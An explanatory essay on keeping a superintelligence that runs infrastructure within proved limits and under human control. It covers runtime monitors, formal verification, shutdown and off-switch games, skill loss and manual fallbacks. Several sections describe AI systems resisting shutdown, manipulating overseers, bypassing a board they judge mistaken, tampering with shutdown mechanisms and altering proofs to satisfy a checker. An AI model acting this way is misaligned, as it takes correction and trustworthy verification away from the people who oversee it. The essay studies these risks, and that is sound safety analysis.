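Suppose a superintelligence controls the flow into a city's water tank, which overflows if the level passes 10 metres. The level can rise by at most 0.5 metres a minute. Engineers add a backup valve that takes 2 minutes to close and a monitor, a small separate program that reads the level and can close the valve. The water could rise by a metre while the valve is closing, so the monitor has to start closing it at 9 metres.

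The tank then can't overflow. Below 9 metres the water is too low to overflow, and from 9 metres on the system no longer decides how much water comes in. This argument doesn't depend on the system's reasons, so it holds even if the system is mistaken, malicious or following a plan that no human could understand.

A real monitor needs a slightly larger margin. If it checks the level every 30 seconds, the water could rise by 0.25 metres between checks. If the sensor can also read up to 0.1 metres too low, the monitor has to take over at 10 − 1 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 8.65 metres. With this guarantee, the city can't routinely use the top 1.35 metres of its tank.

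Engineers call this runtime assurance. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose complex main controller runs alongside a second one based on the older 747. *S3A* (2012) lists pacemakers and remote-controlled cars among other uses, and puts the monitor and backup on a separate processor to protect them from malicious software in the main controller. Google's cooling system, with its local limits and neutral state, worked in much the same way.

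Even the backup can be too complicated to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced that verification with checks during operation. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, their design provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks flying the aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands.

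The tank's guarantee assumes that the sensor is accurate, the valve works, the worst case is correct, and engineers can state the limit exactly. If somebody connects a second pipe and the level can rise by 0.8 metres a minute, a monitor that takes over at 9 metres may let the water reach 10.6 metres. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the monitor and backup must run correctly in every control cycle, because the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

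With an ordinary controller, these premises mostly fail by accident. But a system that ran all infrastructure would also buy the pipes, schedule the valve's maintenance and transmit the sensor's readings. It could make a premise false deliberately, or as a side effect of cutting the maintenance budget. The city would need its own sensor and a crew that regularly tests the valve. Neither requires anyone to understand the system.

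Connecting many tanks is harder, because water kept out of one tank has to go somewhere else. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) handles this with contracts, in which each component's guarantee holds as long as its neighbours meet theirs. A pumping station could guarantee that its flow will never raise the tank's water level by more than 0.5 metres a minute, and the tank's own guarantee could rely on that. Engineers can then use the contracts to prove limits for the whole network. Without such contracts, local protection can make things worse, as it did in the Iberian blackout.

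### Proving that the monitor works

The monitor is also a program and could contain a mistake. Testing it on a thousand floods would show only that it handles those thousand. Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program or machine must or must not do. The next step is to prove mathematically that the program or machine meets the specification in every case that the model of its surroundings allows.

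To prove that the tank stays within its limit, let *h* be the water level in metres and *s* the number of minutes the valve still needs to close. When the monitor acts, *h* is 9 and *s* is 2, so *h* + 0.5*s* is 10. Each minute adds at most 0.5 to *h* and takes 1 from *s*, so *h* + 0.5*s* can't rise. Once the valve has closed, *s* is 0, so *h* is at most 10. Engineers use the same method on far more complicated machines, looking for a quantity that can't increase and showing that it starts low enough.

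Verified software has a good record on a small scale. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's May 2026 plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cites HACMS, a US military research project. The project's verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. But proofs have become much more laborious as systems have grown, and Ammann hopes AI can do most of this work.

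Power grids are among the intended uses, but Ammann writes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She suggests instead training a second network to find a quantity like *h* + 0.5*s* for the grid, and having a small trusted program check it. Like the prices that prove a power plan is cheap, such a certificate may be very hard to find but fairly easy to check. It would prove stability only for the grid described in the model, so a power line missing from the model could make the certificate worthless.

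### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of this idea would extend such guarantees from single machines to advanced AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They propose that developers supply a quantitative guarantee, built from three parts:

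| Part | For the tank | For the drought order |
|---|---|---|
| World model: what each action could lead to | The fastest possible rise and the valve's closing time | The weather, the rivers and the choices of thousands of farmers |
| Specification: which outcomes are acceptable | The level never passes 10 metres | No unacceptable harm to the valley |
| Verifier: a program that establishes that the AI meets the specification | A few lines of arithmetic | A general proof checker, if somebody can find a proof |

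The guarantee may be a proof that a violation is impossible or an upper limit on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. The options for the world model range from having none, to a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from human judges' intuitions to a complete account of everything people might want.

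The top level for the verifier is a proof short enough for people to read, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't think people need that. Checking a formal proof takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people could understand the checker and rely on it instead of reading the proof. The AI system could also remain uninterpretable. This addresses the problem of incomprehensible reasoning, because a checked proof with ten million steps would be as trustworthy as one with ten.

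All the difficulty then lies in the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proved limit holds for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each step is a minute and ε is one in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the proof guarantees only a 59 per cent chance of a year without a violation. Raising that to 99.99 per cent would require an error rate of about two in ten billion per minute. A model of a tank might meet that standard, but it is hard to imagine how anyone would show that a model of a valley did.

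### What ARIA's programme has changed

ARIA has been trying to turn this proposal into working tools through a programme that Dalrymple designed and Ammann now directs. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

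That plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less reason to fund a special team to develop the same abilities. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects continue, and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity. Ammann also now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

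The results ARIA highlights are modest so far. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes, and is using the models to develop tools with industrial partners. In late 2025 the leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. This would provide valuable protection against hackers, probably sooner than a more ambitious project could. However, a firewall controls which messages get through, so it wouldn't show that an AI system could run a grid safely. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

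### 722 manuscripts

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that people can confirm that an answer is correct without following the reasoning. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased AI model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

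Some of the manuscripts were very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If a result has a Lean proof, though, nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is valid, because a computer checks the proof regardless of who wrote it or how strange it looks.

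People had to check the other results by hand, which was slow and turned up mistakes. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a wrong sign invalidated a central argument, and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had been verified in Lean.

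People still have to check what a valid Lean proof proves. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's earlier proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. OpenAI had published a paper in ordinary mathematical language, with a Lean version to confirm it. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper's argument. They warn that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change its meaning to get something Lean will accept.

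This mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. But a reader who trusted the paper's argument because of the Lean certificate would have been trusting an argument that Lean had never checked.

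The same mistake could be more serious in infrastructure. Suppose a city wants a proof that the water level in a tank never passes 10 metres, but the formal specification only limits the level reported by the sensor. The system could supply a valid proof, and the tank could still flood the street if the sensor got stuck. Someone has to compare the specification with what the city meant. This takes a minute for one tank, but a specification for a planet's water might run to thousands of pages, many of them drafted by AI.

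Ammann similarly writes that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking these by having AI systems find cases where two proposed specifications conflict. The drought board might not notice the word "reported" on page 900, but it could easily say whether a flooded street with a normal sensor reading should count as safe.

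### The halting problem

Some computer scientists argue that it is mathematically impossible to guarantee that a superintelligence will stay within safe limits. The best-known argument is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021. It builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

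Turing proved that no program can always determine correctly whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever, which is known as the halting problem. Suppose such a program, Halt, existed. Someone could then write a second program that runs Halt on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. If Halt's answer is that the second program will stop, it runs forever, and if the answer is that it will run forever, it stops. Halt is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

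Alfonseca and colleagues carry this over to harm as follows:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anybody, and then does something harmful, such as opening a dam's floodgates onto a town.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if *T* stops. It therefore harms people if *T* stops and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
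4. By asking Harm about the new program, anyone could find out whether *T* stops. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines containment as stopping a program if it would harm people and allowing it otherwise. This requires knowing whether the program would harm people, which the hypothetical procedure Harm was supposed to determine. The paper also assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, and concludes that nobody can compute how to contain it.

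The proof is valid, but it applies to a checker that must be right about *every* program. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is very pessimistic about confining powerful AI, notes that the result covers only arbitrary programs. Many particular programs are easy to judge. If *T* just adds two and two, it obviously stops, and the floodgates open. A checker can also answer "I can't tell" and refuse to run anything it can't prove harmless. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because such a checker would also refuse some harmless programs. It might reject most of a superintelligence's best ideas, which would make the system less useful.

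*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no general test can sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe. It recommends building AI from parts that engineers have already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. There are infinitely many such systems. Under this approach, engineers would have to design a safe AI to be provable from the start, rather than train a huge model first and look for a proof afterwards.

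Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding option for a model that always finishes its calculation. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, much as the tank's monitor does. However, they warn that the guarantee can fail when the model works in a loop, as an agent does, because the judge approves each output separately, and approved outputs may still do harm together.

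Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted programs with restricted inputs, as in train scheduling, but argue that these methods would be useless for a superintelligence because it would take the state of the whole world as its input. That is a fair objection to proving that the whole system is harmless. It applies much less to the tank, where the monitor restricts the flow of water and the proof doesn't cover the system's program. The halting problem therefore doesn't prevent useful limits. Defining harm is the harder problem, and someone would still have to do it even if computers could decide everything.

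### Harms that nobody wrote down

A tank's limit is a number, but much of what people want from infrastructure isn't. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Measurable substitutes can also fail when a capable system starts to optimise around them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. A table of plausible limits shows how much room they would leave:

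| Proved limit | What the proof depends on | What the system could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The tank stays below 10 metres | The sensor, the valve and the maximum inflow | Leave the tank almost empty |
| Two trains never occupy the same stretch of track | Train detectors and brakes | Cancel all of a town's trains |
| The city always has 60 days of water | A recent survey of the reservoir | Make the farms absorb the whole shortage |
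| No valley loses more than a tenth of its water in a month | Independent flow gauges | Take a tenth every month |

Under the last rule, the system could still take a tenth of a valley's remaining water every month, which would remove 72 per cent of it in a year. It could do this without malice, if it found that the water was worth more elsewhere. People could add a yearly limit, and then another limit for the next gap they discovered, but the system would be much better than they are at finding gaps.

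The physical world is also hard to model completely. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that it can describe the range of things people might do instead of predicting what they will do. An engineer can prove that a tank won't run dry for any demand the pipes can carry, without knowing when anyone will take a shower. This works well when physical equipment limits what people can do, but much less well for a valley where farmers might dig wells, sell their farms, sue or blow up a canal. If a proof had to cover all of these, it might rule out almost every plan.

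They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect that people may sometimes have to choose between an accurate model and one they can understand. A system can also do a lot of damage without an accurate model, for example by draining a reservoir, which takes little foresight.

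The better defence of formal proofs is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a formal model they are at least written down where people can challenge them. Partial guarantees are also worth having. Developers don't need a definition of human welfare to build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, or a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Guarantees against floods, train collisions and the loss of a city's last 60 days of water would rule out some of the worst things an infrastructure system could do, including some that happen too fast for any person to stop. They would protect much less against a slow decline that stays within every limit, so people would still need the gauges, audits and arguments that might reveal one.

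Limits can also conflict. In a severe enough drought, the city can't keep its 60 days of water unless the valley loses more than a tenth in a month. The proofs assumed that the monitor would always have a safe action available, but in this case it has none. A program can flag such a conflict in advance, perhaps by years, but the people who wrote the limits would also have to decide which one to relax.

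## Could people still correct the system or switch it off?

If proved limits conflicted, or the system did harm that no limit covered, people would want to change its goals or instructions, or switch it off. They could do either only if the system let them. They would also have to manage without it for a while, and even a perfectly obedient system might leave them unable to do that.

### Why most goals give a reason to avoid shutdown

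Suppose the system's goal is to supply everyone with water at the lowest cost. Shutting it down would raise costs, so it would have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a fear of death. The same is true of almost any other goal, because a system that is off can do little to achieve it. Correcting the system raises the same difficulty. If the ministry later decides that the system should protect orchards too, and the system judges this change by its present goal, it will count the extra cost and none of the benefit.

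Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that more intelligence doesn't remove the problem, because a system might understand that its programmers meant to give it a different goal and still have a reason to keep the one it has. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite such reasons. It tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It doesn't deceive or manipulate the people in charge. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it repairs the button or at least reports the fault. Any new system it builds must also be corrigible, which would matter a great deal here, since the system would presumably write most of the software that runs the infrastructure.

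One approach is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose the system expects to score 100 by carrying on. If shutting down earns it 20, a press lowers its score by 80, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns it 150, a press raises its score by 50, so it has a reason to alarm people until they press. Both incentives disappear only if the reward is exactly 100. Designers could try to adjust the reward as the system's expected score changes, but a system indifferent to the button also has no reason to keep it working.

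Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing deception isn't enough, because the system would still look for forms of influence over people that don't count as deception under the penalty's definition. They wanted a system that never looks for these, but in 2015 they knew of no design that met all their requirements.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all the requirements for correctability across a range of situations that includes ones where the system can tamper with its own rewards. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method that it claims can make a system with any goal accept updates, and extends the method to new systems that the first one builds. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

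In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that these arguments show as much as people often think. He argues that a system may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. A request to shut down also suggests that carrying on could be disastrous, and a disaster would set back most goals. Thorstad is discussing catastrophes that threaten humanity's whole future, and his reply seems weaker for the drought order. If the board objected to a 30 per cent cut, a superintelligence might conclude only that the board had misunderstood the forecast.

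Experiments haven't settled the question. Some current models have tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, but clearer instructions have greatly reduced or eliminated the tampering. Newer tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026) are only beginning to cover a wide range of ordinary work.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a design that would give a system its own reason to keep its off switch. The system aims to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. If the person reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the system's plan is bad.

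The system moves first. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the system off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the person can tell which.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

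The system therefore does best by leaving the switch alone, provided the person makes no mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, since each mistake either blocks a gain of 10 or permits a loss of 10. Waiting then beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

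The limit of 0.4 is also the system's own chance of being wrong about the action. With these payoffs, whenever the system thinks an action is more likely good than bad, it has a reason to wait only if the person makes mistakes less often than it expects to make them itself:

| System's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
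|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

Even if a drought board was very good and made a mistake in only one decision out of 20, a system that was 99 per cent sure of its order would still have a reason to bypass the board for the public's good. Delay strengthens that reason. At 99 per cent confidence, consulting even a faultless board gains only 0.1, so the system would act alone if the loss from waiting were greater than that.

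People lose little when the system bypasses them if its confidence is justified, but an overconfident system would bypass them too, and that is when they most need the off switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which a programming error about what people might value removes the system's reason to obey. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and assume that it will stop if they complain. It might instead learn which drugs satisfy people most and resist anyone who tried to stop it from handing them out.

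Designers could make the system less sure that its decisions are right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, the system will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes a system less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A system that runs all infrastructure would have an enormous number. The game also assumes that the system already aims at people's good, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

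### What the board knows that the system doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything that matters about the system's action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a system might bypass even a person who reasons perfectly.

In their example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, 1 or 2, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for version 1 is worth +3 if the versions match and −1 if they don't, in which case it fails harmlessly. Code for version 2 is worth +5 if they match and −5 if they don't, in which case it crashes the computer.

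The user can't see which version of the code the assistant has, so if the assistant always asks, the best policy is to approve only on a version 2 computer, which earns (5 − 1)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses the user on version 1 code, even though they have the same aims, because the user knows too little about the code to decide well.

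Garber and colleagues also prove that a system that has all the information the person has never needs to defer. This is a serious problem if one system reads every sensor on the planet. It would have a reason to consult the drought board only if the board had information it lacked. That might come from independent river gauges, or from understanding what the valley means to the people who live there, unless the system could predict that meaning too. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information made the system defer less often, so better-informed boards wouldn't always get more say.

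If the system could tell people everything it had observed, it could leave the decision to them. But a board can't absorb a planet's sensor readings, and Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can also make a system defer less to people.

### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) turn the single decision into a long series. At each step, the system chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the system asks and the human oversees at the same step.

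Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, when the system gains by acting alone instead of asking the human, the human is no worse off. The conditions are that both sides' incentives follow a common measure and that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. The simplest way to meet both is to score the system and the human identically, but that makes the guarantee true almost by definition. Overman and Bayati also prove weaker guarantees for incentives that differ slightly.

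In their first test, they trained a program to take the shortest route on a small simulated map, then added lava that it had never learned to avoid. The penalty was 50 points for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, so a check was worth making if the risk of lava was above roughly 0.4 per cent. The simulated human didn't know the way and could only pick a random safe move. Unsafe moves still fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and both sides learned to intervene at around 28 per cent of steps instead of half. This is encouraging because it shows that an overseer can prevent harm without being as capable as the system. But this overseer could recognise lava, whereas the drought board may not recognise a ruinous order. A second test used tasks such as sending emails and giving guests access to a smart lock, with a language model playing the human.

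In Overman and Bayati's model, the human can't override a system that chooses to act without asking. They deliberately designed the model this way to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible. They also show that oversight worsens the system's work only slightly if each correction does little harm. When the correction is a shutdown, this holds only if shutting down is nearly as good as carrying on, which is probably not true of a city's water supply.

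### How dependence disarms the switch

Now suppose the system obeys every order to stop. Let *H* be the harm it will do if a suspicion about it is correct, and *C* the harm caused by stopping it. If stopping would prevent *H*, it is worthwhile only when the probability that the suspicion is correct is greater than *C*/*H*. If *H* is 100 and *C* is 1, the board should stop the system when that probability is above 1 per cent. If *C* rises to 50, because hospitals would lose power and pumps would fail, the probability has to be above 50 per cent. If *C* is above 100, stopping the system does more harm than it prevents, even when the suspicion is certain to be correct.

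The switch works equally well in all three cases, but gauges, audits and debates would seldom make a board more than 50 per cent sure that something was badly wrong with a plan it couldn't follow. So as people came to depend on the system, they would need better evidence against it before they could responsibly stop it, even though they might be getting less evidence.

This can happen without anyone planning it. For example, a water company that closes an old control room saves money every year but also raises *C* slightly. The system might even recommend the closure for good reasons.

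Dependence also weakens a well-meaning system's reason to accept correction. In the off-switch game, stopping was worth 0. If stopping is worth −8 because the pumps stop too, waiting for a person who errs with probability *e* is worth 2.8 − 11.6*e*. Acting is still worth 2, so the system has a reason to wait only while the person errs less than about 7 per cent of the time, down from 40 per cent. If people could manage without the system, they could bear the consequences of switching it off, and it would have less reason to prevent them from doing so by mistake.

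*The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, a Mail & Guardian opinion article about control rooms, uses the term "operational fallback" for the ability to keep providing essential services without the machine. This ability depends on people who still know how to run those services themselves.

### Skills that fade

Bainbridge saw that operators lose skills they don't use, and newer evidence suggests this can happen quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 patients they examined without AI in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they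 examined without it in the three months after.

A drop of six percentage points matters to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But this was an observational study without random assignment, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months of data also can't show whether the loss would continue or whether practice would reverse it. The result is best taken as a warning that even experts might lose some skill soon after they start to rely on AI.

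Studies of pilots suggest that when automation takes over, thinking skills fade before manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If infrastructure workers are similar, a crew might remember how to close a valve long after forgetting how to tell which valve to close, which is the skill an overseer needs most.

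The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI can make oversight worse, because people practise less as the system takes on more of their work. Pilots and doctors learned their jobs before the machines arrived and can refresh those skills, but a generation that grew up with a superintelligence running the grid would have none to refresh.

### Restoring power by hand

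In December 2015, three regional electricity companies in Ukraine lost the use of their control systems, and around 225,000 customers lost power. Crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. According to Kim Zetter's 2016 account in Wired, power was back in one to six hours, but more than two months later the control centres were still not fully working and staff were still operating breakers by hand. Zetter adds that many American control systems had no manual backup, so a similar failure there could have lasted longer.

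This is good evidence that a fallback can work on a real grid. The crews had switches that a person could move, and they knew which ones to move and in what order. They also had fuel, usable roads, a way to talk to one another and a national grid that was still running. If one system ran all of these and people switched it off, crews might be unable to reach the substations or find out which lines were safe to energise. They would also have to restart a whole planet's infrastructure rather than three companies' networks. Restoring power after the Iberian blackout took up to 16 hours, even though the control rooms still worked and France could help.

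People are also too slow to balance a grid by hand, so the fallback for fast decisions would have to be older automation with fixed rules, as it was at Google's data centres.

### What a fallback would cost

Suppose that once every ten years the board suspects the system, with a 20 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, letting the system continue causes a loss of 100. Without a fallback, stopping the system causes a loss of 50, so the board lets it continue and accepts an expected loss of 20. With a fallback, the loss from stopping is only 5, so the board stops it. The fallback therefore saves 15 a decade, or 1.5 a year, and is worth keeping if it costs less than that. However, it would go unused in nine years out of ten, and would look like waste in those years.

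RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) acknowledges this inefficiency and argues that governments have to coordinate such a reserve, because markets are better at cutting costs than at keeping spare capacity for emergencies. RAND proposes paid training places, incentives for experienced staff to stay, written procedures and a pool of workers who take part in drills and regularly requalify. It cites American states that had to call programmers out of retirement early in the COVID-19 pandemic, because their unemployment benefit systems ran on COBOL, a computer language few younger programmers had learned. Those states were lucky that the retired programmers were available. Grid operators learn much of what they know on the job, so written procedures alone wouldn't replace that knowledge.

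A fallback can provide less than normal service. PCAST (2024), a council that advised the US president on science and technology, recommended planning for "minimal viable services" during attacks and disruptions. For a city, this might mean drinking water at low pressure and power for hospitals, with most factories closed. A more limited fallback is cheaper to maintain, but people lose more services when they stop the system.

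Drills are the simplest remedy. The Mail & Guardian article proposes that control rooms sometimes work with part of their AI unavailable, so that operators learn which decisions slow down and which operations have to stop. A drill would also let the board measure *C* instead of guessing it. Service would be worse during the drill, and the drill might cause the failure it rehearses. The board should choose the dates at random, because a system with advance notice might fill every tank the night before and make the result look better than it would be in an emergency.

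For manual equipment to remain a usable fallback, people would have to forbid the system from redesigning the network beyond what the old methods could handle. A superintelligence could probably run a grid with much less spare capacity than engineers leave today, and simple controllers might be unable to run such a grid at all. Each year, people would give up some of the savings that made the system attractive, even if they never switched it off.

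The board could withdraw the system's authority in stages, which would be milder than a shutdown. The Mail & Guardian article describes a system that first loses its power to act, then may only advise, and finally shows operators the raw data without interpreting it, before they switch to manual procedures. Each stage has its own *C*. If *C* is only 2 for taking away the power to drain reservoirs, the board can do so on a suspicion of just over 2 per cent, provided that this prevents the harm it fears. The article also says organisations should decide in advance what evidence would justify giving authority back. But someone has to notice that the system has become less trustworthy, and the system's own confidence would be a poor guide. If people still depended on its advice, they might also have taken away very little of its authority.

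Regional separation would let people stop the system in one area while neighbouring areas sent power, water and crews. Stopping one region may prevent only that region's share of the harm, so the smaller scale alone wouldn't necessarily make a shutdown easier to justify. The neighbours' aid would help by reducing the damage from the shutdown, and people would learn how to manage shutdowns in other regions. However, separated regions could share less and would lose some joint planning. For example, if ten regions have equally large and independent swings in demand, and each needs 100 megawatts of reserve on its own, they need 1,000 megawatts in total when separated. Connected, they need only about 316, because independent swings partly cancel out.

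Pendleton and colleagues describe their remedies for AI in infrastructure as time-sensitive, because reversing course will become harder and far more expensive as AI becomes part of these systems. A fallback is time-sensitive too. Today the old control rooms are still open and the people who can run a network without AI are still working, so a city would mainly have to pay to keep them. A city that waited twenty years would have to train new crews and rebuild the equipment, and it would probably need the system's help to do both.

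## Can people govern a system they cannot understand?

People already live under authorities whose work they don't understand. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and few passengers could check an aircraft engineer's calculations. They judge both by visible results, such as prices doubling or a plane crashing. The drought board could perhaps treat its system the same way, by setting targets, ignoring the reasoning and replacing the system if it does badly.

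### Judging an authority by its results

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. Suppose twenty farmers share an underground water source. Each has good reason to leave enough for next year, but none of them knows how much the others pump or how quickly the source refills. If a water office knows both, a farmer will do better by keeping to its quota than by guessing, even if she doesn't understand its calculations. The office's authority is limited to decisions where following it helps her in this way, so it doesn't extend to what she plants if she knows her soil better.

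Rost calls this the most promising path to legitimacy for AI in government. However, it requires that people can assess the authority's record, which means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. They can do this tolerably well for a central bank because inflation figures are public, outside economists can dispute the bank's decisions, and countries with other central banks provide a comparison.

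A system that ran a whole planet's infrastructure would have no neighbour to compare it with. It would also change so much at once that nobody could easily work out how the valley would have fared under a different water policy. Rost adds that a superintelligence could predict and influence the measures people would judge it by. It might also understand better than any overseer whether those measures still reflected what people cared about.

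Even a perfect record might not give a system the right to govern. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them. For example, a doctor who knows exactly what a patient should eat isn't thereby entitled to impose that diet.

### Why the checks would fail together

Rost's main argument is that theories of good government rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He draws six requirements from these theories, tests them on existing institutions, and then applies them to a superintelligent authority that has a limited mandate and is at least trying to do its job.

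| Requirement | Existing example | The difficulty with a superintelligence | What Rost thinks would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people can assess the reasons for its decisions | Sentencing software | People can't follow the reasons | New theory |
| Accountability: it has to justify itself and face consequences | Central banks | Overseers can't evaluate its performance | Mainly technical progress |
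| Corrigibility: people can correct or stop it | Roman dictators | It would have to accept limits it could overcome | Technical progress, though he calls this contested |
| Non-domination: people can effectively contest its decisions | The European Commission | The capability gap itself gives it unchecked power | New theory |
| Subsidiarity: it does only what lower levels can't | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | It outperforms the lower levels at almost everything | Better institutions |
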